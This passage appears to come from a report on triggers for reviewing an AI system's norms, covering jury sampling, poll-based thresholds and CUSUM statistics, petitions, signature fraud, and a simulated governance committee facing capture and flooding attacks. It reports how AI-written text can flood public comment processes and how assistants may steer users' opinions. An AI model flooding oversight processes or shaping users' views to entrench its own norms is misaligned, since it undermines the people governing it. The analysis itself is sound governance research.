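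Suppose the developer recruits every year, keeps jurors for five years and expects preferences to move by at most 0.04 a year, on a scale where 0 means identical priorities and 2 means opposite ones. The staleness term is then (5 − 1) × 0.04 / 2 = 0.08. Keeping only the latest year's jurors would reduce it to zero but leave a jury one fifth the size, with a larger sampling term. However, five times as many jurors would cut the sampling term by only about a quarter if each person has six weights, as in Freedman's experiments, and the term shrinks at the rate Freedman expects.

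The staleness term allows for the worst case, in which preferences move the maximum distance in the same direction at every step. If preferences wandered back and forth, older jurors would usually be less out of date. But the jury always lags behind a steady trend, because most of its members joined in earlier years. The committee in the random-walk model, by contrast, starts again from a gap of zero after each review.

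This is a calendar rule for re-elicitation. Freedman has new people recruited at regular steps, with no threshold that would bring a step forward. If re-elicitation became as cheap as Freedman hopes, a developer could do it often and would gain less from a trigger. But because the jury acts directly on the AI's answers, a shift in preferences could change what the AI does without anyone reviewing the written norm or giving reasons.

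Freedman tested the idea only on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted models correctly predicted which of two answers the simulated people would prefer in 86% to 91% of cases. All four voting rules selected the same answer in seven of nine cases for juries of 30 from a single century, but on only one of three questions for juries that mixed the centuries. On gender equality, two rules favored the sixteenth-century jury's choice and the other two favored the twentieth-century jury's. The outcome could therefore depend on the voting rule when a window spans a large change in values.

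None of the experiments ran the sliding window over a series of time steps, so the error bound is proven but untested in practice. The bound also measures preferences only as far as the original basic functions can express them. For example, people might begin to worry about the secrets that the dead person knew about others. If no such concern affected the original comparisons, new jurors' weights may be unable to represent it, and the calculated error could be small even though the jury overlooked the concern completely.

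### Norms are not numbers

The random-walk model has a similar limitation, because it reduces a norm to a level of support. If support for the consent requirement rose from 62% to 70%, the gap would reach 8 points and trigger a review of a norm that had just become more popular. A developer could count only falls, but the threefold advantage would then no longer follow from the derivation. In practice the committee chooses among a few versions of the norm, such as requiring the dead person's consent, accepting a spouse's consent or requiring none. The version most people want might change when support falls from 51% to 49% but stay the same when it falls from 70% to 62%.

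A review doesn't necessarily close the gap either. The committee could keep the norm even though support had dropped to 54%. If the developer measured the gap from the norm, the trigger would be met again the next day. To avoid this, the developer would have to measure from the level of support at the last review. The calculation would then show how up to date the committee's knowledge of public opinion was, not how closely the norm matched it.

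Closeness to current opinion may also be the wrong aim. In the model, the rule that follows the majority most quickly does best, but for a norm that protects a small group from the majority, following quickly is a fault. Under either rule, the gap could also stay small because the norm itself has shaped opinion. Freedman warns that AI systems with outdated values could discourage a society's further moral development. If an assistant that millions of people consult kept refusing to imitate the dead, some of its users might come to think the refusal right. Support would then stay close to the norm, and no threshold would reveal the norm's influence.

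## Can a measured shift in public opinion serve as a trigger?

The trigger rule's threefold advantage over fixed dates rests on the assumption that someone always knows how far public support has moved. A developer would have to learn this from polls, which survey a sample of people over a few days or weeks. Polls can detect a large shift in a whole population quite reliably, but they are much worse at detecting shifts within small groups and may miss changes that the AI system itself is holding back.

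### What the developer has to fix in advance

A promise to review a norm "if public support falls" is too vague to act on. For the invented norm on imitating the dead, a usable rule would have to settle five things:

- The population is all adults in the countries where the developer offers the assistant.
- The question is whether an assistant should imitate a dead person for relatives only if that person agreed to it in life. Its wording and its place in the questionnaire stay the same.
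- The baseline is 62%, the level of support at the last review.
- The size of the shift is 8 points in either direction.
- The shift has to last for two quarterly polls in a row.

Choosing which population to survey is hard because people all over the world use the same assistants. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that the Collective Intelligence Project consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. That is fewer than 900 people per round, or about a dozen per country if every round covered all 70, which is enough for a global average but not for national ones. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a related set of indicators, based on questions about the use, trustworthiness and impact of AI that are repeated every two months. A developer could add questions about its norms to a survey of this kind.

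Even the order of a poll's questions can affect its results. In March 2004, 33% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognize same-sex marriages. The figure was 42% in May and 32% in July (Gallup, *Values and Beliefs*, 2026). Gallup asked about gay and lesbian rights and relations before the marriage question only in May, so the order probably explains much of the difference. But keeping the order constant doesn't guarantee stable results. In 2005, without those earlier questions, support was 28% in mid-March and 39% six weeks later, although the March poll used only half a sample.

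A developer also can't take its baseline from a question that only sounds similar. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 55% of American citizens considered it unacceptable for filmmakers to re-create dead actors with AI, 20% considered it acceptable, and 25% were not sure. The question did not mention consent or relatives, so we can infer little from the answers about support for the invented norm.

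### Same-sex marriage and AI behavior

American opinion on same-sex marriage has changed a great deal, but slowly. Support for legal recognition rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026. Suppose that a developer had tied a norm to this question in 1996, with a threshold of 8 points and a new baseline after each review. Using the polls in which Gallup asked the question after related ones, the trigger would have opened four reviews:

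| Baseline | Poll that opens a review | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | February 1999 | 35% |
| 35% | May 2007 | 46% |
| 46% | July 2013 | 54% |
| 54% | May 2017 | 64% |

The 2007 review would have been premature, since support was back at 40% in 2008 and 2009. Requiring the next poll to confirm the shift would have prevented that review.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Since May 2015, support has never changed by 5 points or more from one poll to the next, so a 5-point trigger that compared each poll with the previous one would never have opened a review. Yet over those years support rose by 11 points and then fell by 6. Each poll therefore has to be compared with the level of support at the last review.

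Opinion on AI can move much faster. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. An 8-point trigger would have led to a review in 2023, but the question is so general that the developer would not have known which norm to review.

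YouGov asks about specific AI behavior. In January 2026, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 American citizens whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do 15 things, and YouGov repeated the questions in April. These are some of the results:

| Share who said AI tools should not be allowed to do this | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Give instructions for making weapons | 81% | 76% |
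| Recommend how people should vote | 73% | 73% |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 63% | 59% |
| Give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 62% | 59% |
| Give personalized legal advice | 49% | 45% |

Opposition fell on ten of the 15 items and rose on one. The largest change, a 5-point drop on weapons, is about as large as chance could produce, partly because each person in April answered only ten of the 15 questions. The share who wanted to allow weapons instructions stayed at 7%, and most of the lost opposition appears to have moved to "don't know". A trigger based on opposition would therefore have registered the drop, but one based on support would have registered no change. Two polls three months apart can't show whether this is the start of a trend.

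### How much two polls differ by chance

Even if nobody changes their mind, two polls will usually give different results, because they question different people. The typical size of this difference is *√(2p(1 − p)/n)*, where *p* is the true level of support and *n* is the number of people in each poll. It is largest when support is 50%. Two polls of 1,000 people then typically differ by 2.2 points, and in 95% of cases by less than about twice that, or 4.4 points.

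Chance alone would cross a 5-point threshold in 2.5% of comparisons. But a developer that polls every quarter makes 16 comparisons with the baseline in four years. If these are treated as independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is *1 − 0.975¹⁶*, or about a third. An 8-point threshold almost eliminates false alarms, at least for perfect random samples.

Real samples are less precise, because pollsters have to weight some respondents more than others to match the population. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults, weighting increased the variance of the results by a factor of 1.67. With the same loss of precision, two polls of 1,000 people could differ by up to 5.7 points by chance.

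| Probability of a false alarm in four years, at most | 5-point threshold | 8-point threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect random samples of 1,000 | 34% | 0.6% |
| Samples of 1,000 with Annenberg's loss of precision | 75% | 9% |

These are upper limits because the 16 comparisons share one baseline poll and are therefore not independent. Allowing for this reduces the 34% to about 22%. Most of the remaining false alarms come from an inaccurate baseline. If the first poll were 3 points too high, every later poll would start 3 points closer to the threshold. Averaging four polls to set the baseline would cut the probability of a false alarm to 7% at most, and is probably the cheapest improvement a developer could make.

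False alarms also add up across norms. With 200 norms and a 5-point threshold, a developer could expect more than 40 false alarms in four years, even from perfect samples. With an 8-point threshold it could expect about one, although weighting might raise that to as many as 17. But the higher threshold can miss real shifts, since a true shift of exactly 8 points has only an even chance of showing up as 8 points or more in any one poll.

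Interviewing the same people again measures a change in opinion more precisely than interviewing new people. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026, about four months apart. Treating the surveys as separate samples gave a rise of 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the rise was 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1, about a quarter narrower. Getting the same precision from separate samples would have taken nearly twice as many people. But people who answer questions about a subject repeatedly may start to think about it more than everyone else does.

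### Adding up small shifts

A simple threshold considers each poll separately, so it ignores the evidence from a series of polls that all point slightly in the same direction. Factories have long used a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to notice when a machine has gone slightly out of adjustment. For a fall in support, it keeps a running total:

*new total = previous total + fall from the baseline − allowance*

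If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. An alarm occurs when the total passes a chosen limit. A second total tracks rises in the same way. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the allowance is usually half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that this choice gives the shortest average delay for a shift of that size, at a given rate of false alarms.

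The error of one poll of 1,000 people is typically about 1.6 points. To detect a shift of that size, the developer would set the allowance at 0.8 points. With a limit of 8 points, six invented polls would set off the alarm, although none of them is more than 4 points below the baseline of 62%:

| Poll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 60% | 61% | 59% | 60% | 61% | 58% |
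| Running total | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

A lower limit brings the alarm forward but causes more false ones. For quarterly polls and an accurate baseline, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 1.6-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 points | 15 years | 1.6 years |
| 6.4 points | 42 years | 2.1 years |
| 8 points | 117 years | 2.6 years |

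The delay in the last row agrees with the 10.38 checks that SigmaXL, a statistics software company, calculates for the same settings. Starting the total at half the limit reduces the delay to 6.35 checks if the shift is already present, but makes false alarms slightly more frequent. A developer might do this just after revising a norm, when it is least sure that it has judged public opinion correctly. A rule that triggers only when a single poll differs from the baseline by three times its typical error, or 4.7 points, would take an average of 44 polls, or 11 years, to detect the same shift.

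But a developer rarely needs to know that support has fallen by 1.6 points, and one poll is usually enough to detect a shift of 10. A small, persistent error can also trigger a CUSUM alarm. If the pollster switched from telephone to web interviews and the change lowered measured support by 1.6 points, the running total would grow just as if people had changed their minds. CUSUM is more useful when each poll includes only a few people from the relevant group.

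### Groups too small to see

The religious minority in the invented case makes up 3% of the population, so a poll of 1,000 people includes about 30 of its members. Two samples of 30 can differ by about 25 points by chance, so comparing two polls could not reliably detect a smaller shift in the group's opinion. The national figure would not reveal the shift either, since even a complete reversal within the group would move it by at most 3 points.

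Pollsters often don't publish results for groups this small. In its January survey, YouGov printed asterisks instead of results for respondents outside its three main racial categories because there were only 79 of them. A 3% group would have had 34 respondents.

Larger groups can also change their views without changing the overall figure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely moved, at 46%, so a trigger based on the overall figure would have missed two shifts of more than 10 points. The samples came from an online panel whose members were not chosen at random, but both shifts are too large for ordinary sampling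 error to explain.

The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage is similarly uneven. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats remained at 87%. Overall support fell by only 6 points.

One solution is oversampling, which means interviewing more members of a group than its share of the population would supply. With about 300 members in each poll, an 8-point shift within the group exceeds chance variation. An ordinary poll would need 10,000 respondents to include that many, but a poll of 1,000 that oversamples the group needs only about 270 extra interviews. The pollster then gives the group's answers less weight, so that the group still counts for 3% of the national result. Finding these people is difficult because there may be no complete list of a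 religious minority's members, and a pollster who recruits them through places of worship will find the most observant ones.

CUSUM is a cheaper but slower alternative. For a group of 30, one poll is typically off by about 9 points, so CUSUM could detect a 9-point shift after about ten quarterly polls. This takes more than two and a half years and requires a baseline from far more than 30 people.

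Giving each group its own threshold multiplies the number of comparisons. With ten groups of 300 people, quarterly polls would produce 160 comparisons in four years. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%, the developer would have to set each group's threshold at about 15 points. The developer might do better to set thresholds only for the groups a norm affects most, such as the religious minority and the recently bereaved.

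### When the assistant influences the answers

Polls measure opinions that AI systems may have helped to form. At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The model has three main quantities:

- *E* is the set of values that would serve a person best in current circumstances.
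- *V* is the set of values the person actually holds.
- *M* is the assistant's picture of the person's values.

At each step, people learn from experience and move a fraction *w* of the way toward *E*. The assistant also pulls them a fraction *α* of the way toward *M*, its picture of what they used to value. Meanwhile the assistant updates that picture by a fraction *λ* of its distance from their present values:

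*change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)*

*change in M = λ(V − M)*

Suppose that circumstances change at a constant speed *v*. After a while, people and assistants move at that speed too, but some distance behind. The assistant can keep pace only if *λ(V − M) = v*, so the gap between person and assistant settles at *v/λ*. This gap pulls the person back by *αv/λ* at every step. To keep moving at speed *v* anyway, the person has to fall far enough behind circumstances for learning to make up the difference:

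*E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw)*

The assistant's lag is the person's lag plus the gap between them. The default settings are 0.1 for *α*, 0.1 for *λ* and 0.05 for *w*. Each distance in the table is a multiple of *v*, so a lag of 40 means people hold the values that suited circumstances 40 steps earlier.

| Assistant's influence (*α*) | People's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
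| 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 130 | 10 |

The gap stays at 10 however strong the influence becomes. Tomašev and colleagues do not discuss review triggers, but their equations imply that people could fall three times as far behind their circumstances without disagreeing with their AI assistants any more than before. A trigger based on that disagreement would therefore not go off.

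Unlike a personal assistant's picture of its user, a written norm stays the same between reviews, so we can hold *M* fixed in the first equation. We can then infer that if circumstances change once and stay put, people settle a fraction *w/(α + w)* of the way from the norm to the values that would serve them best. At the default settings, this fraction is one third. If poll figures behaved in the same way, an 8-point shift in the polls would mean that circumstances had justified a shift of 24 points. With an influence of 0.5, the fraction is one eleventh, and the same 8-point shift would mean that circumstances had justified a shift of 88 points. A poll would still move in the right direction, but the threshold might be far too high.

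Tomašev and colleagues chose these settings for a simulation and did not estimate them from real users, so the figures show only how the mechanism works. There is some evidence that the influence is real. They cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about the people it was debating, was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In both experiments the AI was trying to change people's minds. An assistant that only refuses to imitate the dead probably has a weaker effect on each user, but it may have millions of users.

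Assistants may also make people less likely to change their minds. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 44.5% of people reported being more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and only 4.8% reported being less certain. These self-reports may be wrong, but if they are right, public opinion would move less for reasons unrelated to whether a norm is sound.

A developer could look for such effects by comparing people who use AI heavily with people who don't use it. If support for a norm fell among non-users but held steady among heavy users, the assistant might be sustaining that support. However, the two groups differ in age and in many other ways, and non-users hear about AI from friends who use it. A survey may also include too few non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey included 253 people who had not used AI in the past month, and two samples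 of that size can differ by almost 9 points by chance, even before weighting.

### Is public opinion a reason to reopen a moral question?

Some people will object to any opinion trigger because a majority can be wrong about morality. In 1996, 68% of Americans opposed legal recognition of same-sex marriage, but its supporters had no reason to treat that figure as an argument against them. Their case also didn't weaken when support fell by 6 points after 2023.

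The usual reply is that a trigger only opens a review, so public opinion determines when the committee meets but not what it concludes. This is a good answer for norms that depend partly on public acceptance, such as how readily an assistant should give legal advice. A shift in opinion about such a norm may mean people have had new experiences with the technology, and the committee should find out what they were.

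The reply is less convincing for norms that protect a small group from a majority. The share of Americans who told Gallup that changing one's gender is morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026. If a developer had tied a norm against demeaning transgender people to that question, with an 8-point shift as the trigger, the norm would have come up for review this year. The committee might well have kept it, but transgender people would have had to defend their protection as public opinion turned against them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their model, which treats every change in circumstances as one that people should adapt to. They note that attachment to older values could protect people if a society began to abandon human rights.

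A developer could therefore exempt some protective norms from national opinion triggers, or tie them to the views of the people they protect. For the rest, it could require the committee to justify any revision without relying on the poll that opened the review. In the invented case, a fall in support to 54% would require the committee to hear the arguments about consent again, but it could not cite the 54% as its reason for letting relatives imitate people who had never agreed to it.

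## Can petitions and new moral arguments serve as triggers?

A national poll can hardly detect a change of mind within a group as small as the religious minority in the invented case. A petition can, because only the people who care have to sign it. A new moral argument can come from a single person. But people can forge signatures, and counting is not enough to judge whether an argument deserves a review.

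### Three petition systems

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland all promise citizens something in return for a fixed number of signatures:

| System | Signatures | Time to collect them | What the signatures secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Citizens' Initiative | 1 million | 12 months | A hearing and a reply with reasons |
| UK Parliament petition | 10,000 | 6 months | A written reply from the government |
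| UK Parliament petition | 100,000 | 6 months | Consideration for a debate |
| Swiss popular initiative | 100,000 | 18 months | A national vote |

Through the European initiative, citizens ask the Commission, which proposes EU laws, for a new proposal. Organizers need signatures from at least seven member states. Officials then meet them within a month, and the European Parliament holds a public hearing within three, according to the European Commission. The Commission must explain what it will do or why it will not act. By June 2026 it had registered 136 initiatives and answered 14, according to its results page. The first, on access to water, contributed to higher standards for drinking water. The Commission answered another, against keeping farm animals in cages, in June 2021, and five years later it still listed only scientific reviews, field visits and legal assessments as results. The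 European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts the lack of binding outcomes among the system's main weaknesses.

British petitions are much easier to start, but few attract many signatures. *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019* analyzed 116,846 petitions. Officials rejected 56% of them, about half of those for duplicating an open petition. Only 1% reached 10,000 signatures, and 0.15% (180 petitions) passed 100,000. The government answered nearly every petition that qualified for a reply after 2015, typically in about 400 words and sometimes by copying an earlier answer.

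MPs almost always debate petitions with 100,000 signatures, but the debates are not binding. More than three million people signed a petition for a new general election in late 2024 and early 2025. MPs debated it, but the government refused the request, according to the official record from UK Government and Parliament. Finn's Law, which protects police animals, was a rare success. BBC's *Clarkson for PM, attacks on police dogs* reports that the petition for it gathered 130,000 signatures in 11 days and the law took effect within three years.

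The Swiss initiative is the only one of these systems that forces a decision. Citizens usually submit the exact text of a constitutional amendment, and Parliament may not alter it. According to the factsheet *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (Parlamentsdienste, 2025), Parliament must decide on its recommendation within 30 months of receiving the signatures, and the popular vote must follow within another 10 months. Extensions can add 18 months. Such deadlines would have helped the petitioners who asked American regulators to act on greenhouse gases.

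Swiss voters have accepted only 26 of the 229 initiatives put to them since 1891, according to *Switzerland's referendum habit*, a Financial Times article that Swissinfo republished. But an initiative can change the law without winning. From 2007 to 2023, Parliament recommended rejecting 26 initiatives but passed a related measure of its own for each, and organizers withdrew 12 of them. In those 12 cases, the petition put the question on the agenda, and Parliament found an answer that the petitioners could accept.

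A petition for a norm review would require the developer to reconsider the norm by a deadline and publish its reasons, but the developer could keep the norm. British MPs declined to debate 14 of the 180 largest petitions because they had recently debated the same subject. A developer could adopt a similar rule and refuse a second petition on the same norm for a year after a review, unless the petitioners raised something new.

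### A threshold that a minority can reach

Whether a petition helps a small group depends on how many of its members would have to sign. If the religious minority were 3% of the population in each place, and nobody else signed, the thresholds would require these shares:

| Threshold | Share of the whole population | Share of the minority |
|---|---|---|
| UK, for a reply | 0.014% | 0.5% |
| UK, for a debate | 0.14% | 5% |
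| European Union | 0.22% | 7% |
| Switzerland | 1.1% | 37% |

The true shares would be higher for the European Union and Switzerland, because both exclude children, and Switzerland also excludes foreign residents. The European rule also requires a minimum number of signatures from each of the seven countries, so a minority that lives mostly in two or three countries could not succeed alone even if all its members signed.

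A developer can work backward from the smallest group it wants to hear:

*highest workable threshold = group's share of the population × share of its members who will sign*

If one in 20 members of a minority will sign a petition, and the minority makes up 3% of the population, it can trigger a review only if the threshold is at most 0.15% of the population. That is close to the British threshold for a debate. A threshold this low would not necessarily overwhelm the developer. In Britain, petitions on all subjects of national politics passed the debate threshold only about 22 times a year between 2011 and 2019. However, other groups of the same size could also trigger reviews, including people who want to abolish a norm that protects the minority.

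Some of those most affected by a norm cannot sign a petition. The dead cannot object to being imitated, and a family that never learned of the norm will not look for a petition about it. Petitioning may also be risky. The BBC reports that the woman who started Britain's largest online petition, against leaving the EU, received death threats. Members of a small religious group might not want a technology company to hold a list of their names.

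### Forged signatures and fake comments

In September 2024 the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* revealed a criminal investigation into forged signatures. According to The Star's *Swiss investigate alleged referendum fraud* (2024), the Federal Chancellery, which oversees national votes, had indications of false signatures for about 12 initiatives but did not think that votes had taken place mainly because of them. Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities search companies over fake initiative signatures* later reported that authorities had learned of around 30,000 allegedly forged signatures for some 20 initiatives since October 2022. That averages 1,500 per initiative, or 1.5% of the required number, which would matter only if the count were close to the threshold.

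Undetected forgeries could be far more common. Noémie Roten, co-president of an advocacy group, hired a firm to collect about 10,000 signatures and found that nearly a third appeared to be fake, as ABC News' *Prosecutors probe allegations of fake voter rolls in Switzerland's vaunted direct democracy* reports. The fakes included bogus addresses and false birth dates. This was one firm on one job, so the proportion may not apply elsewhere.

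Many Swiss campaigns pay firms to collect signatures, which gives collectors a reason to invent some. A retired politician told the Financial Times that, according to a saying, one million francs can buy 100,000 signatures, or ten francs each. At that price, even the number of genuine signatures depends partly on a campaign's budget. Switzerland's upper house nevertheless rejected a ban on paid collection in September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums* (2026).

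Stricter checks also have drawbacks. In November 2026 the Swiss government declared its measures against forgery effective. In *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»*, Bernet (2026) also reported a foundation's estimate that within a year officials had struck out about 10,000 signatures they would once have accepted. According to a photo caption in the same article, the fields on the forms are too narrow for some people whose disabilities make writing difficult.

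Fraud was much worse in a system that did not verify identities. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality", the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had spent $4.2 million to submit 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, about 50 cents each, many in the names of real people who had never agreed. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit another 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

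The FCC had no threshold, and American agencies are supposed to weigh the content of comments rather than their number. If 100,000 comments had been enough to require a review, either campaign could have triggered dozens. A developer that counts user accounts instead of verified people would be similarly vulnerable, because one person can open many accounts.

It could contact 500 signers chosen at random, rather than all of them, and ask whether they had really signed. If most of them answered, it could estimate the share of forgeries to within about four points and subtract that share from the total. An independent firm could make the calls and destroy the names afterward, which might reassure the religious minority.

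### What cheap AI-written text changes

Many of the fake comments from 2017 repeated the same few templates with small changes, so analysts could recognize them. Stanford researcher Ryan Singel set aside the form letters and found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 unique comments opposed repeal. Original wording was reasonable evidence that a real person had cared enough to write.

A large number of comments is no longer good evidence that many people wrote them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a now primitive language model to submit 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho, more than half of all the comments the government received. People he tested did no better than guessing at telling them from human comments. Current models can write millions of different comments, each with its own invented life story, for far less than 50 cents apiece.

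Many real people also use AI to write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text of complaints to the US agency that protects financial consumers. Use was somewhat higher in less educated areas. A developer that discarded AI-written submissions would lose genuine complaints, perhaps especially from people who find formal writing hard.

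A developer should therefore judge the arguments for a review separately from how many people want one. It has to read each argument and judge it on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it, and measure demand by counting people with verified identities, whatever they write.

### A simulated committee under attack

Reading takes time, and an opponent can exploit that. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which no signatures are needed and any citizen can put a provision of an AI constitution before a committee. The simulation has 1,000 citizens and runs for 100 rounds:

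1. In each round, 20 citizens propose new provisions. Another 50 look at existing ones and may claim that a provision is contested.
2. A committee of 50 votes on these items in the order in which they arrive, and can handle 20 per round. Developers hold half the seats, and a random draw of citizens fills the rest for the whole run.
3. Every ten rounds, the committee returns to all contested provisions and votes on whether the disagreement persists.

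Some citizens are bad actors who either propose harmful provisions (a "capture" attack) or flood the committee with claims of disagreement (a "dilution" attack). A run succeeds if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless, and the process tolerates a given share of bad actors if at least 95% of runs with that share succeed. It tolerated 55% bad actors under capture, 65% when they split evenly between the two attacks, and 80% under dilution.

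The success measure makes flooding look milder than it is, because it considers only what the committee adopts and not what it never reaches. The last two columns below are averages over every share of bad actors from zero to 100%:

| | No bad actors | Capture | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items still waiting at the end | 465 | 444 | 2,737 |
| Harmless proposals adopted in time | 77% | 67% | 40% |
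| Genuine disagreements recognized | 82% | 83% | 46% |

At 20 items per round, the committee would need 137 more rounds to clear the average queue under flooding, which is longer than the whole simulation. Even with no bad actors, it would need 23 rounds. The 20 new proposals alone use all its capacity, so every claim of disagreement lengthens the queue. Proposals and claims also share one queue, so a flood of false claims delays both. A developer could give them separate queues and limit how many claims each verified person may file.

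The tolerated shares depend heavily on who sits on the committee. Beltoft and colleagues assume that every developer is honest. With developers in half the seats, 55% bad actors among citizens means only about 28% on the committee. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad actors, under the mixed attack, the results for different committees were as follows:

| Seats held by developers | Adopted provisions that were harmless (median) |
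|---|---|
| 0% or 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% or 100% | 100% |

This follows almost directly from the model's setup, since an honest majority cannot be outvoted. But if developers wanted to keep a question closed, the same majority would leave citizens powerless to open it, and the model omits this danger. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers more seats reduces citizens' real power.

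They also chose the other settings rather than measuring them. For instance, an honest member recognizes a harmful proposal 85% of the time, and bad actors never coordinate the way the broadband campaign did. No provision becomes harmful or stops being harmful during a run, so the simulation cannot compare dates with triggers for values that shift. One provision in five becomes permanent as soon as the committee settles it, and no argument can reopen it. The percentages are therefore a poor guide for a real committee, but a real committee could plausibly face a similar backlog. Any process that lets one person demand attention needs a quick way to screen those demands.

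### When is a moral argument new?

Courts face the same problem when prisoners ask them to reopen old convictions. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) decides which convictions go back to an appeal court after the ordinary appeals are over. Under a law of 1995, it may normally refer a conviction only if two conditions hold:

- There is an argument or evidence that nobody raised at the trial or on appeal.
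- Because of it, there is a real possibility that the court will overturn the conviction.

In exceptional circumstances, the CCRC can refer a conviction without anything new.

Requiring that an argument be new is useful for norms only if the developer keeps a record of the arguments it has already considered. Beltoft and colleagues want every statement in an AI constitution to be traceable to the reasons and sources behind it. With such a record, a certifier could check in an afternoon whether an argument was new. In the invented case, the developer might have recorded that it weighed the dead person's dignity and the family's grief. If someone then raised the objection about other people's secrets, the certifier could see from the record that the developer had overlooked it.

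The "real possibility" condition is harder to apply because the CCRC has to predict what the appeal court will do. The court has overturned roughly two thirds of the convictions referred to it by the CCRC, which suggests that the CCRC refers mainly strong cases. But it has also missed some, including that of Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. Tests found another man's DNA in 2007, but the CCRC turned down his applications in 2012 and 2020. It did not refer his case until 2023, when the court cleared him. A cross-party commission of British parliamentarians had recommended in 2021 that the CCRC should judge cases for itself instead of predicting the court's decision.

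The problem would be worse for norms. If a certifier tried to predict how the developer's committee would vote, they would reject every argument that the committee was too stubborn to accept. It would be better for the certifier to ask whether the norm would have to change if the argument were sound. The argument about secrets passes this test, since the dead person's consent cannot cover what other people told that person in confidence. The certifier would also have to screen out arguments that no reasonable person could accept, and leave the rest to the review.

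Beltoft and colleagues use a different test for which provisions count as contested. The disagreement must persist after informed deliberation, belong to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concern values rather than facts that evidence could settle. Whoever proposes contested status must show that the disagreement meets these criteria, but doesn't have to present anything new. The religious minority argued from the beginning that nobody should imitate the dead, so the CCRC's test would normally keep its case closed permanently. Under contested status, the committee would reconsider the case at every scheduled review.

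### Four hard cases

Suppose the developer launches its assistant in a country where 40% of people, rather than 3%, believe that nobody should imitate the dead. Their argument is old, so a strict novelty rule would exclude it. But the CCRC's test also accepts new evidence, and the number of people whom a norm offends is evidence about its effects. The developer could reopen the norm for that reason. If the disagreement persisted after deliberation, it would also meet the criteria for contested status.

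Jeremy Bentham's argument about animals is a harder case. In a footnote to a book published in 1789, the English philosopher wrote that the question was whether animals could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Britain passed its first national law against cruelty to farm animals in 1822. A certifier trying to predict Parliament's vote in 1789 would have seen no real possibility of a law, but in 1800 a bill to ban bull-baiting failed by only two votes. Bentham's argument had stayed the same while its chances improved, so a test based on those chances would have opened the question only after opinion had begun to change. The constituency criterion would have failed too, because animals cannot organize and Bentham had few allies. A certifier who asked only whether the law would have to change if the argument were sound would have answered yes in 1789.

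An AI system could produce a thousand arguments against the consent requirement in minutes. A certifier who spent 15 minutes on each would need more than six working weeks to read them. Most would probably repeat a few ideas, and the British rule against duplicates suggests how to deal with them. The developer could group the arguments by their central reason, compare each group with the record and read one example from each. It could also require the person who submits them to choose the best one, which would shift the work to that person. Rejecting them all because an AI wrote them would be a mistake, since one might be sound and new. Sorting them with the developer's own model would be risky, because the developer trained it to follow the norm being challenged and it may dismiss objections too quickly.

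Finally, an argument may be sound even if nobody supports it. Around 1785 Bentham also wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He never published it, and it first appeared in print in 1978, 11 years after England had begun to decriminalize such acts. No petition or poll in 1785 would have revealed any support for his view. A trigger that accepts arguments from individuals could have registered it, but only if Bentham had dared to submit it. A developer that wants to hear such arguments should accept anonymous ones. It can do so safely if it judges arguments by their content, because the number of people who support them then doesn't matter.

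### Do arguments lead public opinion?

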